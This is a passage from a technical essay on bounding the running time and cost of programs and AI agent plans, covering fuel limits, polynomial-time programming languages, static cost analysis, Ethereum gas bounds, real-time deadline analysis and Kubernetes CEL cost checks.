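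With this rule, there are at most n unfoldings. Total resource use is therefore at most n times that of one complete pass, including every model call, tool call and inner loop in the body. But the rule excludes programs structured like merge sort, such as an agent that divides a question in two and starts a copy of itself on each half. Threaded fuel allows such programs and still limits their total resource use.

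### Who chooses the fuel, and what running out shows

Proofs about programming languages usually don't fix a particular amount of fuel. In *Functional Big-step Semantics*, Owens, Myreen and colleagues (2016) define the meaning of a small C-like language by an interpreter with threaded fuel, which falls by one each time a loop repeats. By their definition, a program terminates if it finishes normally on some amount of fuel, and runs forever if it runs out on every amount. A program that needs 2^65536 units therefore counts as terminating, just like one that needs ten. These definitions let them prove that a compiler preserves the behaviour of programs that stop and keeps endless programs endless.

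A reviewer needs to know the fuel value. In McBride's scheme the caller supplies it, and in $\lambda_A$ it is the maximum number of steps set in the agent's configuration file. If an agent plan sets its own fuel, the reviewer has to check both the value and that the plan cannot compute a larger one while running. It is safer for the reviewer to choose the fuel and for the harness to enforce it.

An "out of fuel" result shows that the amount of fuel supplied was not enough. Owens and colleagues prove that if a program finishes on some amount of fuel, it gives the same result on any larger amount, so a program that runs out on 100 units would also run out on any smaller amount. The result does not show that the program runs forever, since the program might have finished on 101 units.

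A program may already have acted by the time it runs out of fuel. Owens and colleagues extend their language with input and output, and show that extra fuel never changes what a program has already written. A run that stops early has therefore done the first part of what the longer run would have done, such as sending the first 30 emails.

These results assume that the outside world gives the same replies each time. Owens and colleagues ensure this by fixing the whole stream of inputs in advance. A language model may answer differently on a second attempt, so a plan that finished on 50 units of fuel yesterday could run out with 60 today. The limit on threaded fuel still holds, but one successful run doesn't show that the same amount will be enough next time.

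The result should also show when the fuel has run out. When a $\lambda_A$ loop's fuel reaches zero, the loop returns its latest input, which is text, just like a finished answer, so the next step in the plan could mistake a half-finished draft for the final version. This could happen fairly often. Liu examined 835 agent configurations from GitHub and found 95 with a cap on the number of steps but no explicit way to finish. As far as those files show, these agents stop only when they reach the cap.

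If the fuel runs out, a reviewer may want to grant more without restarting the run. McBride describes a way to do this in Agda, another proof assistant, which can evaluate expressions with parts missing. The user leaves the amount of fuel blank, then adds one unit at a time and resumes the evaluation after each, for as long as they are willing to wait. A harness could do something similar by saving the state of a run when the fuel reaches zero. If the reviewer approves another ten units, the agent continues from that point without paying for the same model calls or sending the same emails again.

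## Can a language guarantee polynomial time, and is that enough?

A language designer can also control running time without a budget, by choosing language rules that allow only polynomial-time programs. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length. Several languages guarantee this and can still compute every function that an ordinary program can compute in polynomial time. They exclude the towers of powers that three nested loops can build in the LOOP language. However, the guarantee does not specify the power or the constant, so a reviewer cannot use it to calculate how many steps a program might take.

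The length of a number x, written |x|, is how many binary digits it has. One billion has 30, so a loop that makes one pass per digit makes 30 passes, while LOOP would make a billion. Even a single LOOP can therefore take time exponential in the length of its input.

### Cobham's stated size limits

Alan Cobham presented the first such system in 1964. It uses recursion on notation, which removes the last binary digit at each step instead of subtracting one:

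- f(0, y) = g(y)
- f(xi, y) = h_i(x, y, f(x, y)), where xi is x with the digit i (0 or 1) added at the end

Computing f(x, y) therefore takes only |x| recursive steps. This alone does not keep the running time polynomial, because the result could double in length at every step. Cobham also required the programmer to name a function k, already defined in the system, that f never exceeds, so every intermediate result has polynomial length. To make large enough limits available, he included the starting function 2^(|x|·|y|), whose length is roughly the product of its inputs' lengths. Cook's *A Survey of Classes of Primitive Recursive Functions* (1967) already treats the functions definable this way as the polynomial-time functions.

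The rule's weakness is that it depends on how a program behaves. In general, a compiler cannot determine from the program's text alone whether f stays below k, so someone has to prove it for each definition.

### Normal and safe arguments

In *A New Recursion-Theoretic Characterization of the Polytime Functions* (1992), Bellantoni and Cook removed the stated limits. They write a function as f(x; a), with normal arguments before the semicolon and safe arguments after it. A program can recurse on a normal argument but not on a safe one, though it can add or remove digits at the end of a safe argument and test the last digit.

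The system starts from these functions:

- the constant 0
- projections, which return one of their arguments unchanged
- s_0(; a) = 2a and s_1(; a) = 2a + 1, which add the digit 0 or 1 at the end
- p(; a), which removes the last digit
- C(; a, b, c), which returns b if a is even and c if a is odd

Programmers can build further functions in two ways. In both, x and a can stand for several arguments, and r and t for several functions. Safe composition puts functions inside one another:

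- f(x; a) = h(r(x; ); t(x; a))

Safe recursion on notation defines a function by removing digits:

- f(0, x; a) = g(x; a)
- f(yi, x; a) = h_i(y, x; a, f(y, x; a)), if yi is not 0

In safe composition, r supplies a normal argument to h, so r may not use the safe arguments a. A program can therefore use a normal value as a safe one, but never the reverse. In safe recursion, h_i receives the result of the recursive call as a safe argument. Together, the two rules prevent a program from recursing on a result while the recursion that produced it is still running. A compiler can check both rules by looking at which side of the semicolon each value is on.

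These rules limit the size of every result. Murawski and Ong (2004), in *On an interpretation of safe recursion in light affine logic*, state the limit as follows. For every function f in the system there is a polynomial q such that

|f(x; a)| ≤ q(|x|) + the length of the longest safe argument.

Recursion preserves this property. If g and h_i satisfy it with polynomials q_g and q_h, then each step of the recursion adds at most q_h to the length of the longest safe value. There are |y| steps, so the steps and g together add at most |y| times q_h plus q_g, which is again a polynomial in the lengths of the normal arguments. The running time is polynomial too, because there are |y| steps and each works on values of polynomial length.

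Bellantoni and Cook proved that the functions definable with only normal arguments are exactly the polynomial-time functions. The usual proof that every polynomial-time function is definable this way simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If the machine stops within p(|x|) steps, the program first builds a number with p(|x|) digits, then recurses on that number, performing one machine step per digit. The tape can remain a safe value because each step changes only the few digits next to the machine's current position.

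### Joining numbers and doubling them

Concatenation, which joins the digits of two numbers, fits the rules if one argument is normal and the other safe:

- concat(0; y) = y
- concat(xi; y) = s_i(; concat(x; y)), if xi is not 0

With x = 10 and y = 11 in binary, the recursion removes the 0 and then the 1 from x. It reaches concat(0; 11) = 11, appends the 1 and then the 0, and returns 1110. The result has |x| + |y| digits, which agrees with the size limit. A program can also join a normal number to itself with dup(x; ) = concat(x; x), which turns 10 into 1010.

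Repeating dup a number of times that depends on the input would be dangerous:

- f(0) = 2
- f(xi) = dup(f(x)), if xi is not 0

The value starts as 10 in binary, and its length doubles for every digit of x. A 10-digit input gives a 2,048-digit result, and a 40-digit input gives a result of 2.2 trillion digits. Bellantoni and Cook's rules do not allow this definition because it passes the recursive result f(x), which is a safe value, to dup, which needs a normal value because it recurses on its argument.

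Rewriting dup cannot avoid this. If dup took only a safe argument a and no normal arguments, the polynomial q in the size limit would be a constant, so 2|a| would have to be at most |a| plus a constant, which is false when a is long enough. The LOOP program for 2^N has the same fault as f, because the outer loop keeps doubling the value that sets how many times the inner loop repeats.

The rules allow doubling a fixed number of times, which is harmless. In dup(dup(dup(x; ); ); ), each call finishes before the next one starts and uses only normal values, and the result has 8|x| digits.

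Small changes to the rules can allow much longer running times. In *Cyclic Implicit Complexity*, Curzi and Das (2022) study a version in which recursive calls can be nested. This version computes exactly the elementary functions, which include towers of powers of any fixed height. They add a further restriction to restore the polynomial bound.

### Other ways to reach polynomial time

Neil Jones obtained the same class from programs that build no new data. These programs are called cons-free, after "cons", the Lisp operation that adds an item to a list. *Polynomial Time and Dependent Types* (Atkey, 2023) describes a version for numbers. A program can loop over its input, and can copy the input so that a nested loop can run over it too. With k nested loops over an input of size n, the innermost code runs n^k times. The program cannot add one to a number and then loop over the result. If it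 could, it could build addition, then multiplication by repeated addition, then exponentials by repeated multiplication.

Other systems come from linear logic, in which a proof uses each assumption exactly once unless a special mark permits copying. These proofs can serve as programs, so limiting copying also limits running time. In bounded linear logic, the programmer writes polynomials into the types to state how often a program may use a value. Light linear logic needs no polynomials, because its marks record how many levels of iteration produced a value and prevent the program from feeding that value back in at a lower level.

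Light affine logic is a variant in which a program may also leave values unused. Murawski and Ong compared it with Bellantoni and Cook's system. Repeated doubling requires both copying and joining values, and they found that each system prevents it by forbidding only one of these steps. Bellantoni and Cook's system forbids joining two safe values, while light affine logic forbids copying one.

Martin Hofmann's language LFPL, from 1999, treats size as a limited resource. Glover and Hoffmann (2026) give a full modern account in *LFPL*. Adding an item to a list uses up one token, called a diamond, and removing the item returns it. A program cannot create or copy diamonds, so its lists can never be longer in total than its input. A function that doubles a number by recursion gets one diamond back at each step but needs two, so the compiler rejects it.

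### A language can compute a function and still refuse the obvious algorithm

These theorems are about functions, meaning which output belongs to which input. Many algorithms can compute the same function, so a language that has a program for every polynomial-time function may still not allow the algorithm a programmer would naturally write.

Insertion sort is an example. To sort a list, the program sets the first item aside, sorts the rest by calling itself, and inserts the item where it belongs:

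```
sort(empty list)        = empty list
sort(first, then rest)  = insert(first, sort(rest))
```

In insertion sort, insert has to recurse through the sorted list to find the right place for an item. That list is the result of sort's own recursive call, so it is a safe value, and Bellantoni and Cook's rules don't allow recursion on safe values. The rules therefore exclude insertion sort, even though it runs in polynomial time. On 1,000 items it makes at most 499,500 comparisons, and each insertion makes the list only one item longer.

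Their theorem ensures that some program in the system sorts lists, if only by simulating a Turing machine that sorts them. But the person or language model writing the program has to find a different algorithm.

LFPL accepts insertion sort, because taking off the first item releases a diamond and insert uses it to put the item back. Glover and Hoffmann list linear-time list reversal and division by a constant among the other natural algorithms LFPL accepts. The tradeoff is that LFPL rejects other harmless programs, such as one that doubles a number once, even though this is fast. Glover and Hoffmann show that a program can still compute a result longer than its input if it returns that result as a special kind of stack instead of a list.

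A better set of rules could accept more programs, but it would still have to reject some that run in polynomial time. Meyer and Ritchie's argument about telling fast LOOP programs from slow ones applies here too, with exponential work in place of the tower of powers. A checker that accepted all polynomial-time programs and no others would solve the halting problem.

### Is there a tool that people can use?

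PolyC, a small C-style language, comes closest to guaranteeing polynomial time. Chen, Fu and Long built a type-checker and an interpreter for it, and their paper, *A Programming Language for Feasible Solutions* (2025), proves that its programs compute exactly the polynomial-time functions. Every loop must run once for each binary digit of a whole number of a special type, iint, and a program cannot create or change an iint inside a loop. The basic language has no multiplication, because repeated squaring would double a number's length on every pass.

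Chen and colleagues wrote a graph search, a merge sort and a solution to the knapsack problem in PolyC, replacing recursion with loops because the language has no recursive functions. The merge sort has three levels of nested loops, each allowed as many passes as there are items. For 1,000 items, multiplying these limits gives a billion passes, although merge sort needs only about 10,000 comparisons. The program leaves its innermost loop early, but the loop limits do not reflect this.

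Other recent work is further from everyday programming. Atkey combined polynomial-time languages with dependent types, which can express facts about values. This lets a programmer prove in one language that a sorting program runs in polynomial time and that its output is sorted. Atkey checked the main proofs in the proof assistant Agda, but describes practical systems as a long-term goal.

Glover and Hoffmann checked their account of LFPL in about 7,000 lines of Istari, a newer proof assistant. While preparing the account, they found several errors in Hofmann's proof that LFPL can compute enough functions, and they replaced the proof with a simpler one. They also construct an explicit polynomial for each program. For list reversal it is 2n + 4, counting only function calls and uses of recursion, at one unit each. A reviewer could use such a formula, and LFPL inspired tools that infer similar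 formulas for less restricted languages.

According to Glover and Hoffmann, the programming language Koka uses LFPL's types to ensure that certain programs can reuse the memory that holds their input instead of requesting more. *(Implicitly) Characterizing Probabilistic Polynomial Time as Used in Cryptography* (2026) extends the theory to programs that make random choices.

### How long polynomial time can be

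Meyer and Ritchie's objection to a bound of x^7 applies to all these languages. For an input of length 1,000 and a machine that executes a billion steps a second, the exponent makes an enormous difference:

| Steps for input length n | Steps at n = 1,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| n^2 | 10^6 | 1 millisecond |
| n^3 | 10^9 | 1 second |
| n^5 | 10^15 | 11.6 days |
| n^7 | 10^21 | 31,700 years |
| n^16 | 10^48 | 3 × 10^31 years |

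The last row is less far-fetched than it looks. Murawski and Ong report that in light affine logic, the general time bound for a program with k levels of iteration has the exponent 2^(k+3), which is already 16 for a single level. Many such programs finish far sooner, but a reviewer who had only the theorem would have to plan for the full bound.

Some PolyC programs really do grow this fast. In a slightly simplified notation, the following block doubles x once for every pair of digits in z:

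```
z = x
for i < size(z):
    for j < size(z):
        x = x + x
```

The program declares z as an iint and changes it only outside the loops, so the type-checker accepts the block. If x starts as 1,000, which has 10 binary digits, the block doubles it 100 times and leaves it with 110 digits. A second copy of the block brings it to 12,210 digits, and a third to about 149 million. A fourth would double x about 2.2 × 10^16 times. Even at a nanosecond per doubling, this would take 257 days, and the result would take up 2.8 petabytes.

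The four blocks fit in about twenty lines, and for large inputs the length of the result grows like n^16. Chen and colleagues prove a general limit with the exponent d^k, where d is the nesting depth and k is the number of loops in sequence. Here d is 2 and k is 4. Two more blocks would raise the exponent to 64.

PolyC's guarantee therefore holds for each program separately, and a longer program can have a larger exponent. Chen and colleagues show that across all programs, the length of a run can be doubly exponential in the program's size. An agent's language model may write a new plan for every task, so a reviewer can't work out the exponent for one program and reuse it.

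The constant can matter as much as the exponent. A program that takes 10^20 · n steps runs in linear time, but at a billion steps per second it needs over 3,000 years for an input of length one. Chen and colleagues cite two algorithms as evidence that theory does not always predict practice. The Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices has an unusually low exponent, but its constant is so large that nobody uses it. The simplex method for planning problems can take exponential time in the worst case, but it is usually fast and is widely used.

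Theorists treat polynomial time as the standard for feasible computation. Atkey derives this standard from three assumptions: going through the whole input once is feasible, doing one feasible computation after another is feasible, and doing a feasible computation once for every item in the input is feasible. Each use of the last assumption can multiply the running time by another factor of n. Allowing unlimited uses is convenient for theory, because a definition that stopped at n^3 would exclude some combinations of programs that it accepted separately. But someone with a limited budget cannot keep applying the assumption indefinitely.

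### Tool calls as oracles

Almost all the work in an agent plan happens in model and tool calls, outside the language the plan is written in. Complexity theorists model this kind of arrangement as a program querying an oracle, an outside source that answers any question in a single step, however much work the answer would really take.

Suppose the oracle only answers yes or no. A program that takes at most n^2 steps can then ask questions totaling at most n^2 characters. If the oracle is a tool that takes m^2 steps to answer a question of m characters, all the answers together take at most n^4 steps. The total is still polynomial, but the exponent has doubled. At n = 1,000 and a billion steps per second, the program's own steps take a millisecond, while the tool could take about 17 minutes.

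Long answers cause more trouble, because a program can send an answer back as the next question. Suppose a plan has a single short loop that asks a model to double the length of a draft, each time using the previous result. After 20 calls, a 1,000-word draft grows to about a billion words, even though each call only doubles its length.

In the 1990s, Bruce Kapron and Stephen Cook worked out what polynomial time should mean when an oracle's answers can be long. They describe the oracle by a function L, where L(m) is the length of its longest answer to any question of at most m characters. A time limit can use L as well as the input length n, as in n^2 + L(3·L(n)), provided L is nested only a fixed number of times. The expanding draft breaks this condition if the number of expansions depends on the input.

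If the harness cuts off every answer at B characters, L(m) is at most B, and the limit becomes an ordinary polynomial in n and B. The number of calls and the amount of text passed between the plan and its tools are then polynomial. The limit doesn't cover the time and money the tools use, because the theory counts each answer as a single step, even if it comes from a test suite that runs for an hour.

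PolyC's rule for adding built-in operations could serve as a test for tools. The operation must run in polynomial time, and its result may exceed the longest value the program currently holds by at most a polynomial in the lengths of the values that control loops. A search tool that returns at most 10,000 characters meets the length condition, but the model that doubles a draft does not. The time condition is harder to meet because nobody can prove how long another company's server will take. A harness would have to replace the proof with a time limit on each call.

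Glover and Hoffmann faced a smaller version of the same problem. When an LFPL program calls a function that it receives from outside, you can tell from the program's text how much computation making the call takes, but not what the function will do. They solve this by calculating a separate polynomial from the function's code and adding it. A reviewer usually doesn't have the code of a remote tool, and so can't calculate a polynomial for it.

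### Is the fact-checking plan polynomial?

The fact-checking plan retrieves up to d documents, extracts up to c claims from each, and checks each claim up to r times. Whether it runs in polynomial time depends on how the caps are written. If d is written as an ordinary number, the input 1000000 has only seven digits but allows a million documents, so the number of calls can grow exponentially with the length of the input. If d is written as a row of a million marks, the number of calls is polynomial in the length of the input, even though the bill is the same.

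Chen and colleagues encountered this with the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The standard solution takes time proportional to the limit's numerical value, so PolyC accepts it only if the limit is written as a row of ones, with 11111 standing for 5.

PolyC would also reject the fact-checking plan as written. The plan gets each list of claims inside the loop over documents and then loops over that list, but in PolyC a value set inside a loop cannot control another loop. The plan's author would have to fix the number of passes in advance, by giving every document c places for claims and skipping the empty ones. The harness already cuts the list off at c, so this extra work would save the user nothing.

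The rewritten plan passes the check. It makes one search, up to d calls to extract claims, and up to two calls for each attempt to check a claim. For d documents, c claims per document and r attempts per claim, that is at most 1 + d + 2dcr calls. With 3 documents, 5 claims per document and 2 attempts per claim, the maximum is 64 calls, or $0.64 at one cent each. With 1,000 of each, the plan still passes as polynomial, but the maximum is just over two billion calls, or about $20 million.

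## Can a checker compute a cost bound before the program runs?

A checker can compute a static cost bound for many programs and reject the rest, although Meyer and Ritchie showed that no checker can recognise every fast program. The fact-checking plan is an easy case. With caps of 50 documents, 20 claims per document and 3 attempts per claim, it makes at most 3,050 model calls and 3,001 searches, and a reviewer can confirm both figures by hand.

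### Counting the calls in the fact-checking plan

The basic method uses four rules:

- A single operation costs its listed maximum.
- Steps in sequence cost the sum of their costs.
- A choice between branches costs as much as the test plus the more expensive branch.
- A loop costs the largest number of passes times the largest cost of one pass.

The checker starts with the innermost step and works outward. With d, c and r again as the caps on documents, claims and attempts, the counts are:

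| Part of the plan | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 1 |
| One claim | r | r |
| One document | 1 + cr | cr |
| Whole plan | d + dcr | 1 + dcr |

Setting d = 50, c = 20 and r = 3 gives the 3,050 model calls and 3,001 searches. If each call or search costs at most a cent, the bill is at most $60.51.

If nothing limits d, the checker can only give the bound as a formula, 61d model calls and 60d + 1 searches. A reviewer can't compare this with a budget without a limit on d, but can see that each extra document could add 121 calls, 61 to the model and 60 to search.

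When a plan uses several resources, applying the rule for branches to each resource separately can overstate the total cost. Suppose the author changes the plan so that an attempt makes two model calls for a claim about numbers, and one search and one model call for any other claim. Taking the larger figure for each resource gives two model calls and one search, although no attempt makes all three. If a model call costs 1 cent and a search costs 5, the branches cost 2 and 6 cents, but the separate maximums add up to 7. A reviewer who cares only about money can get the tighter bound of 6 cents by converting each branch's resource use to money before comparing the branches.

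The loop rule usually adds more slack, because it treats every list as full and every claim as needing all its attempts. A run that finds 30 documents with 8 claims each and averages 1.2 attempts per claim makes 318 model calls, about a tenth of the bound.

### Recurrences and prepaid work

Multiplication also overstates the total work when some passes always do less work than others. Suppose a plan compares each new document with all the earlier ones. With 50 documents, the last pass makes 49 comparisons, so the loop rule gives 50 × 49 = 2,450. The actual total is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49 = 1,225.

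A stronger method is to express the cost as a recurrence, an equation that gives the cost for one input size in terms of the cost for smaller sizes. The recurrence for the number of comparisons is T(1) = 0 and T(n) = T(n − 1) + n − 1. Its solution is T(n) = n(n − 1)/2, which gives 1,225 comparisons for n = 50.

Recurrences also handle functions that call themselves. Merge sort calls itself on each half of its list. If the list length n is a power of two, the number of calls C(n) satisfies C(1) = 1 and C(n) = 1 + 2C(n/2). The solution is 2n − 1, which matches the earlier count of 1,048,575 calls for 524,288 items. A function that calls itself on only one half has C(n) = 1 + C(n/2) and makes 20 calls on the same list.

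A solution is easy to check by substitution, though finding one may take a specialised program. In the merge sort equation, replacing C(n/2) with 2(n/2) − 1 gives 1 + 2(n − 1) = 2n − 1, which matches the solution C(n) = 2n − 1.

Neither method does well when one pass can do a lot of work only because many earlier passes did little. Suppose a plan reads 1,000 messages and adds each to a batch. Whenever a message mentions a new customer, the plan makes one model call for every message in the batch and then empties it. A single pass might make 1,000 calls, so the loop rule gives a bound of a million calls. But the whole run makes at most 1,000, because each message enters the batch only once and is removed after its call.

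Amortised analysis turns this observation into a calculation. It assigns the program's state a number called the potential, here the number of messages in the batch, and charges each step its actual cost plus the change in potential:

- Adding a message makes no calls and raises the potential by 1, so the charge is 1.
- Emptying a batch of k messages makes k calls and lowers the potential by k, so the charge is 0.

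The potential starts at zero and never becomes negative, so the total charge is at least the number of calls. A thousand messages therefore lead to at most a thousand calls. In Jan Hoffmann's language RAML, the compiler looks for suitable potentials automatically and infers polynomial bounds from them.

### Costs written into types

A type states what kind of value a function takes and returns. Some type systems add a cost, so a checker can combine functions without rereading their code. *Resource-Bounded Type Theory* (Mannucci and Thuro, 2025) describes a system that distinguishes the budget r, the bound b that the typing rules compute, and the actual cost k. The aim is to guarantee k ≤ b ≤ r. The rules mostly follow the familiar method of adding the bounds of steps that run in sequence and taking the larger bound where the program branches.

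The resource can be time, gas or a list of several quantities. One example adds up time, memory and depth across a sequence of steps. Adding works for time but overstates peak memory, because two steps that each need a gigabyte can often use the same gigabyte, one after the other.

The theorems cover only programs without recursion. For a recursive function such as binary search, the programmer separately proves a bound, such as log₂ n + 5 (with the logarithm rounded up), in the proof assistant Lean. Mannucci and Thuro's everyday tool scores programs by features such as size, and they don't claim the scores match the formal bound.

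As printed, the rules can also give a bound that is too low. Suppose a function takes another function g and returns the pair (g(1), g(2)), and the program passes it a function whose body costs 100. The rules count the 100 once, when the function is passed, and add only a small fixed cost for each call to g. The computed bound is 100 plus three of these fixed costs, but the run costs 200 plus the same three. The proof is wrong because one of its lemmas assumes that replacing a variable with a value never changes the cost, which is false when the value is a function. Liu's bound for $\lambda_A$ fails for a similar reason.

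The sequel, *Resource-Bounded Martin-Löf Type Theory* (Mannucci and Thuro, 2026), includes the cost in the function's type and adds it at every call, so the second call to g counts too. The cost can also depend on the argument. For example, a function that sums a list of n numbers can have a cost of cn + d in its type, where c and d are constants, so calling it on a list of 50 adds 50c + d. For an agent plan, a type could similarly specify that the extraction step takes one document, returns at most 20 claims and makes one model call.

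### Gas bounds for Ethereum contracts

In *Don't Run on Fumes*, Albert, Correas and colleagues (2021) tested static analysis on a very large number of real programs. Their tool, Gastap, tries to find an upper bound on the gas that each public function in an Ethereum contract can use. The Solidity compiler, which translates most contracts into machine instructions, can give only a constant bound, so it reports infinity if the gas depends on the size of some data.

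Gastap works on the machine instructions. It maps the possible jumps between them, then works out how the sizes of values change from one block of instructions to the next. It uses both to build cost equations, finds a ranking function for each loop, and solves the equations. In a lottery contract, for example, one function searches a list of n entries for the winner. Gastap calculates that this function uses at most 1,555 + 779n gas for executing instructions, plus 15 for memory.

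The gas used by some instructions depends on the state of the blockchain. Storing a value used 20,000 gas if the location was empty and 5,000 if it wasn't. *Running on Fumes* (Albert, Gordillo and colleagues, 2018), which describes an earlier version of the tool, explains that the analysis always assumes the larger amount. The gas for memory depends on the highest location the program reaches, so the tool looks for a maximum over the run instead of adding up the memory used by each step.

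Albert and colleagues ran the 2021 version on 318,093 functions from 34,460 contracts. For the gas charged for instructions, the results were:

| Result | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bound | 266,401 | 83.75% |
| Formula | 20,648 | 6.49% |
| Analysis ran out of time | 19,935 | 6.27% |
| Gas shown to be finite, but no bound found | 9,189 | 2.89% |
| No ranking function found | 1,685 | 0.53% |
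| Control flow too complex | 235 | 0.07% |

The tool bounded 90.24% of the functions. It took 407.5 hours, or about 4.6 seconds per function, and spent two-thirds of that time solving equations. The success rate slightly overstates what the tool can handle, because the researchers had already excluded 116 of 9,760 source files that it could not translate or could not translate in time. Recursion and functions passed as arguments caused most of the translation failures.

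Gastap rarely failed to prove termination and far more often ran out of analysis time. For many of the functions with finite gas but no bound, the analysis could no longer determine a value in memory. One of the functions without a ranking function sells lottery tickets. It repeatedly subtracts the minimum bet from the payment until too little is left. The contract sets the minimum once, when its owner installs it, in code that Gastap does not analyse. Gastap therefore cannot rule out a minimum of zero, which would make the loop run forever. When the researchers supplied the missing line, Gastap found a bound. An agent plan that reads its caps from a separate configuration file could cause the same failure.

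Gastap also finds loops that a reader would miss. In one short function, the only loop in the source code copies a list of v values into storage. The compiler adds two more, one to load the list and one to erase the s values already in storage. Gastap's gas bound is 5,768 + 3v + 5,057s + 40,451v. If storage holds 1,000 old values, erasing them can take over five million gas even when the new list is empty.

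Among the 300 most valuable accounts with public source code, 67% of the formulas came from loops over stored lists and 11% came directly from values the caller passes in. Stored lists can grow after a reviewer has approved the code. For example, the lottery's payout step always runs with a limit of 400,000 gas. According to the bound, it is safe with up to 15 players, but a sixteenth could leave the contract permanently stuck.

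The researchers compared the bounds with the gas used in 4,054 real transactions. More than half of the bounds were at least 50% too high, and some were 200 to 600% too high. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the looseness because it uses the average gas for each function, not the most gas any transaction used. Assuming that storage locations were already in use brought the bounds much closer to the gas used, but a bound based on that assumption fails whenever a location is empty. The bounds were still useful for their main purpose. In 132 of the transactions the contract ran out of gas, and each time the sender's limit was below the bound, so a check beforehand would have given a warning.

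### Loop languages in which growth is decidable

Gastap sometimes gives no answer. A language designer can avoid this by weakening the language until a checker can always decide how fast a program's values grow. In 2008 Amir Ben-Amram, Neil Jones and Lars Kristiansen did this for a loop language. Its programs can copy, add and multiply variables, run one of two blocks, and repeat a block up to X times. A checker can decide in polynomial time whether a program's values and running time stay within a polynomial of its inputs.

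The checker tracks how each variable's new value depends on the old ones. In these three loops, only the second causes exponential growth:

```
loop X:  Y = Y + Z      # Y gains at most X times Z
loop X:  Y = Y + Y      # Y can double on every pass
loop X:  Y = Z + Z      # Y is at most twice Z
```

The second loop uses the old value of Y twice to compute the new one. The same can happen through several variables, as when a loop sets Y to Y + Z and then Z to Y, so the checker has to trace how variables depend on each other from one iteration to the next.

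The language achieves this by leaving out data tests and exact loop counts. Either block of a choice may run, whatever the variables hold, and a loop over X may stop after any number of passes up to X. A program therefore cannot reliably simulate another machine, and Meyer and Ritchie's undecidability proof requires such a simulation.

Later work tested how much designers can add back to the language. Ben-Amram showed in 2010 that a checker can also handle an instruction that sets a variable to zero, although the problem becomes much harder (PSPACE-complete). With Kristiansen, he then showed that requiring loops to make exactly X passes makes the question undecidable, even for a tiny language with ordinary assignments. In 2019 Ben-Amram and Geoff Hamilton gave a method that computes the bound itself for programs in the original language. Whenever a polynomial bound exists, the method finds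 one that is tight up to constant factors.

A checker can apply these results to an ordinary program by ignoring its tests and allowing its loops to stop early. The simplified program can do everything the original can, so a polynomial bound for it also holds for the original. But it can also do things the original can't, so the checker may correctly find exponential growth in the simplified program even when the original is always fast.

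The fact-checking plan loses little in this translation, because its loops already stop early when a list is short or a claim is settled. The method would show that the number of calls grows in proportion to dcr, but it ignores constant factors, so a reviewer who wanted the figure of 3,050 would still have to count the calls.

### Deadlines in safety-critical software

Engineers who build aircraft and car controllers use static bounds to decide whether software will meet its deadlines. Worst-case execution-time analysis usually has three stages. The first finds the maximum number of passes for each loop, the second finds the maximum time for each block of instructions, and the third finds the slowest path through the program.

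The input sizes come from the program itself or from its engineers, who fix the length of each buffer and write down any loop limit the tool cannot compute. The time for each instruction comes from a detailed model of one particular processor. This time depends on what ran before the instruction, especially on whether the data is already in the cache, a small, fast memory.

Suppose reading a value takes 1 cycle from the cache and 50 cycles from main memory. If a loop reads the same value 1,000 times, only the first read is slow, and the total is 1,049 cycles. If an analysis can't prove that the value stays in the cache, its bound must be 50,000 cycles. Tools therefore often analyse the first pass of a loop separately from later passes.

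For the third stage, a common technique treats the number of times each block runs as an unknown. The tool writes constraints on these numbers, such as that a loop body runs at most 20 times each time the program enters the loop. It then uses a solver to find the largest total time the constraints allow. An engineer who knows that two slow branches never run together can add this as a constraint to get a tighter bound.

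Airbus has used a tool of this kind, aiT, on flight-control software. In published evaluations from the early 2000s, the bounds were typically tens of per cent above the longest observed times for processors that the tools modelled well. Multicore chips are harder to analyse because traffic from one core can delay another core's access to memory.

### Kubernetes rejects expensive rules

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across many machines. Its users can define new kinds of record and attach validation rules, such as a rule that a minimum must not exceed a maximum. A central program, the API server, runs the rules whenever someone saves a record, so one slow rule could delay everybody. Users write the rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL), in which every expression is certain to stop, but the Kubernetes developers still added a cost check.

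When someone submits a definition, the Kubernetes API server calculates a worst-case cost for each rule and rejects the definition if the cost is too high. It measures cost in abstract units that don't depend on the hardware, so the same rule and data always have the same cost. According to the Kubernetes reference page on CEL, a simple comparison counts as 1 unit and writing out a list counts as at least 40. Matching a regular expression counts as about the length of the pattern times the length of the text, which is the worst case for the engine that Kubernetes uses.

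The author can supply the sizes by declaring a maximum length for each list and string. The Kubernetes guide to custom resources gives the example of a rule that checks whether every string in a list contains a certain phrase. Without declared limits, the server rejects the rule for exceeding the budget by a factor of more than 100. The server accepts the same rule when the list is limited to 25 strings of at most 10 characters each.

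The developers considered making authors declare a limit for every list, but found that they could work out missing limits from the maximum request size. A request to the server can't exceed 3 megabytes, and the smallest list item takes two bytes, so no list can have more than about 1.57 million items. In tests described in Kubernetes' design document, *KEP-2876* (2021), going through a list of that length took about 400 milliseconds. The developers multiplied this by five for safety and concluded that most rules with a single loop didn't need a declared limit. An agent harness could likewise work out a missing cap on the number of documents if the search service limits the size of its replies.

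These default sizes make the bound very loose for nested lists. The server accepts a rule that compares every number in a list with 5, even if the list has no declared limit, but it rejects the same rule for a list of lists. If both levels had their worst-case size, the rule would make about 2.5 trillion comparisons, but a 3-megabyte request can contain at most about 1.57 million numbers in total.

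Kubernetes combines the static check with lower run-time limits. The code documentation on pkg.go.dev gives a static limit of 10 million units per rule and 100 million for all the rules in a definition. In *package cel* (2025), the run-time limits are 1 million units per evaluation, or roughly 0.1 seconds, and 10 million per record. A rule that runs once per record can therefore pass the static check with a worst case of 5 million units, and the server may still halt it at 1 million. The high static limit compensates for some of the looseness in the static estimate. *Kubernetes CRD Validation Using CEL* (Google Open Source Blog, 2023) explains that a rule usually exceeds this limit only if it does quadratic or worse work on data of unlimited size.

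The calculated cost can be too high or too low. Red Hat recorded a bug in which the calculation ignored the declared maximum length of fields that can hold either a number or a string. The resulting costs were so high that the server rejected reasonable rules until developers fixed it.

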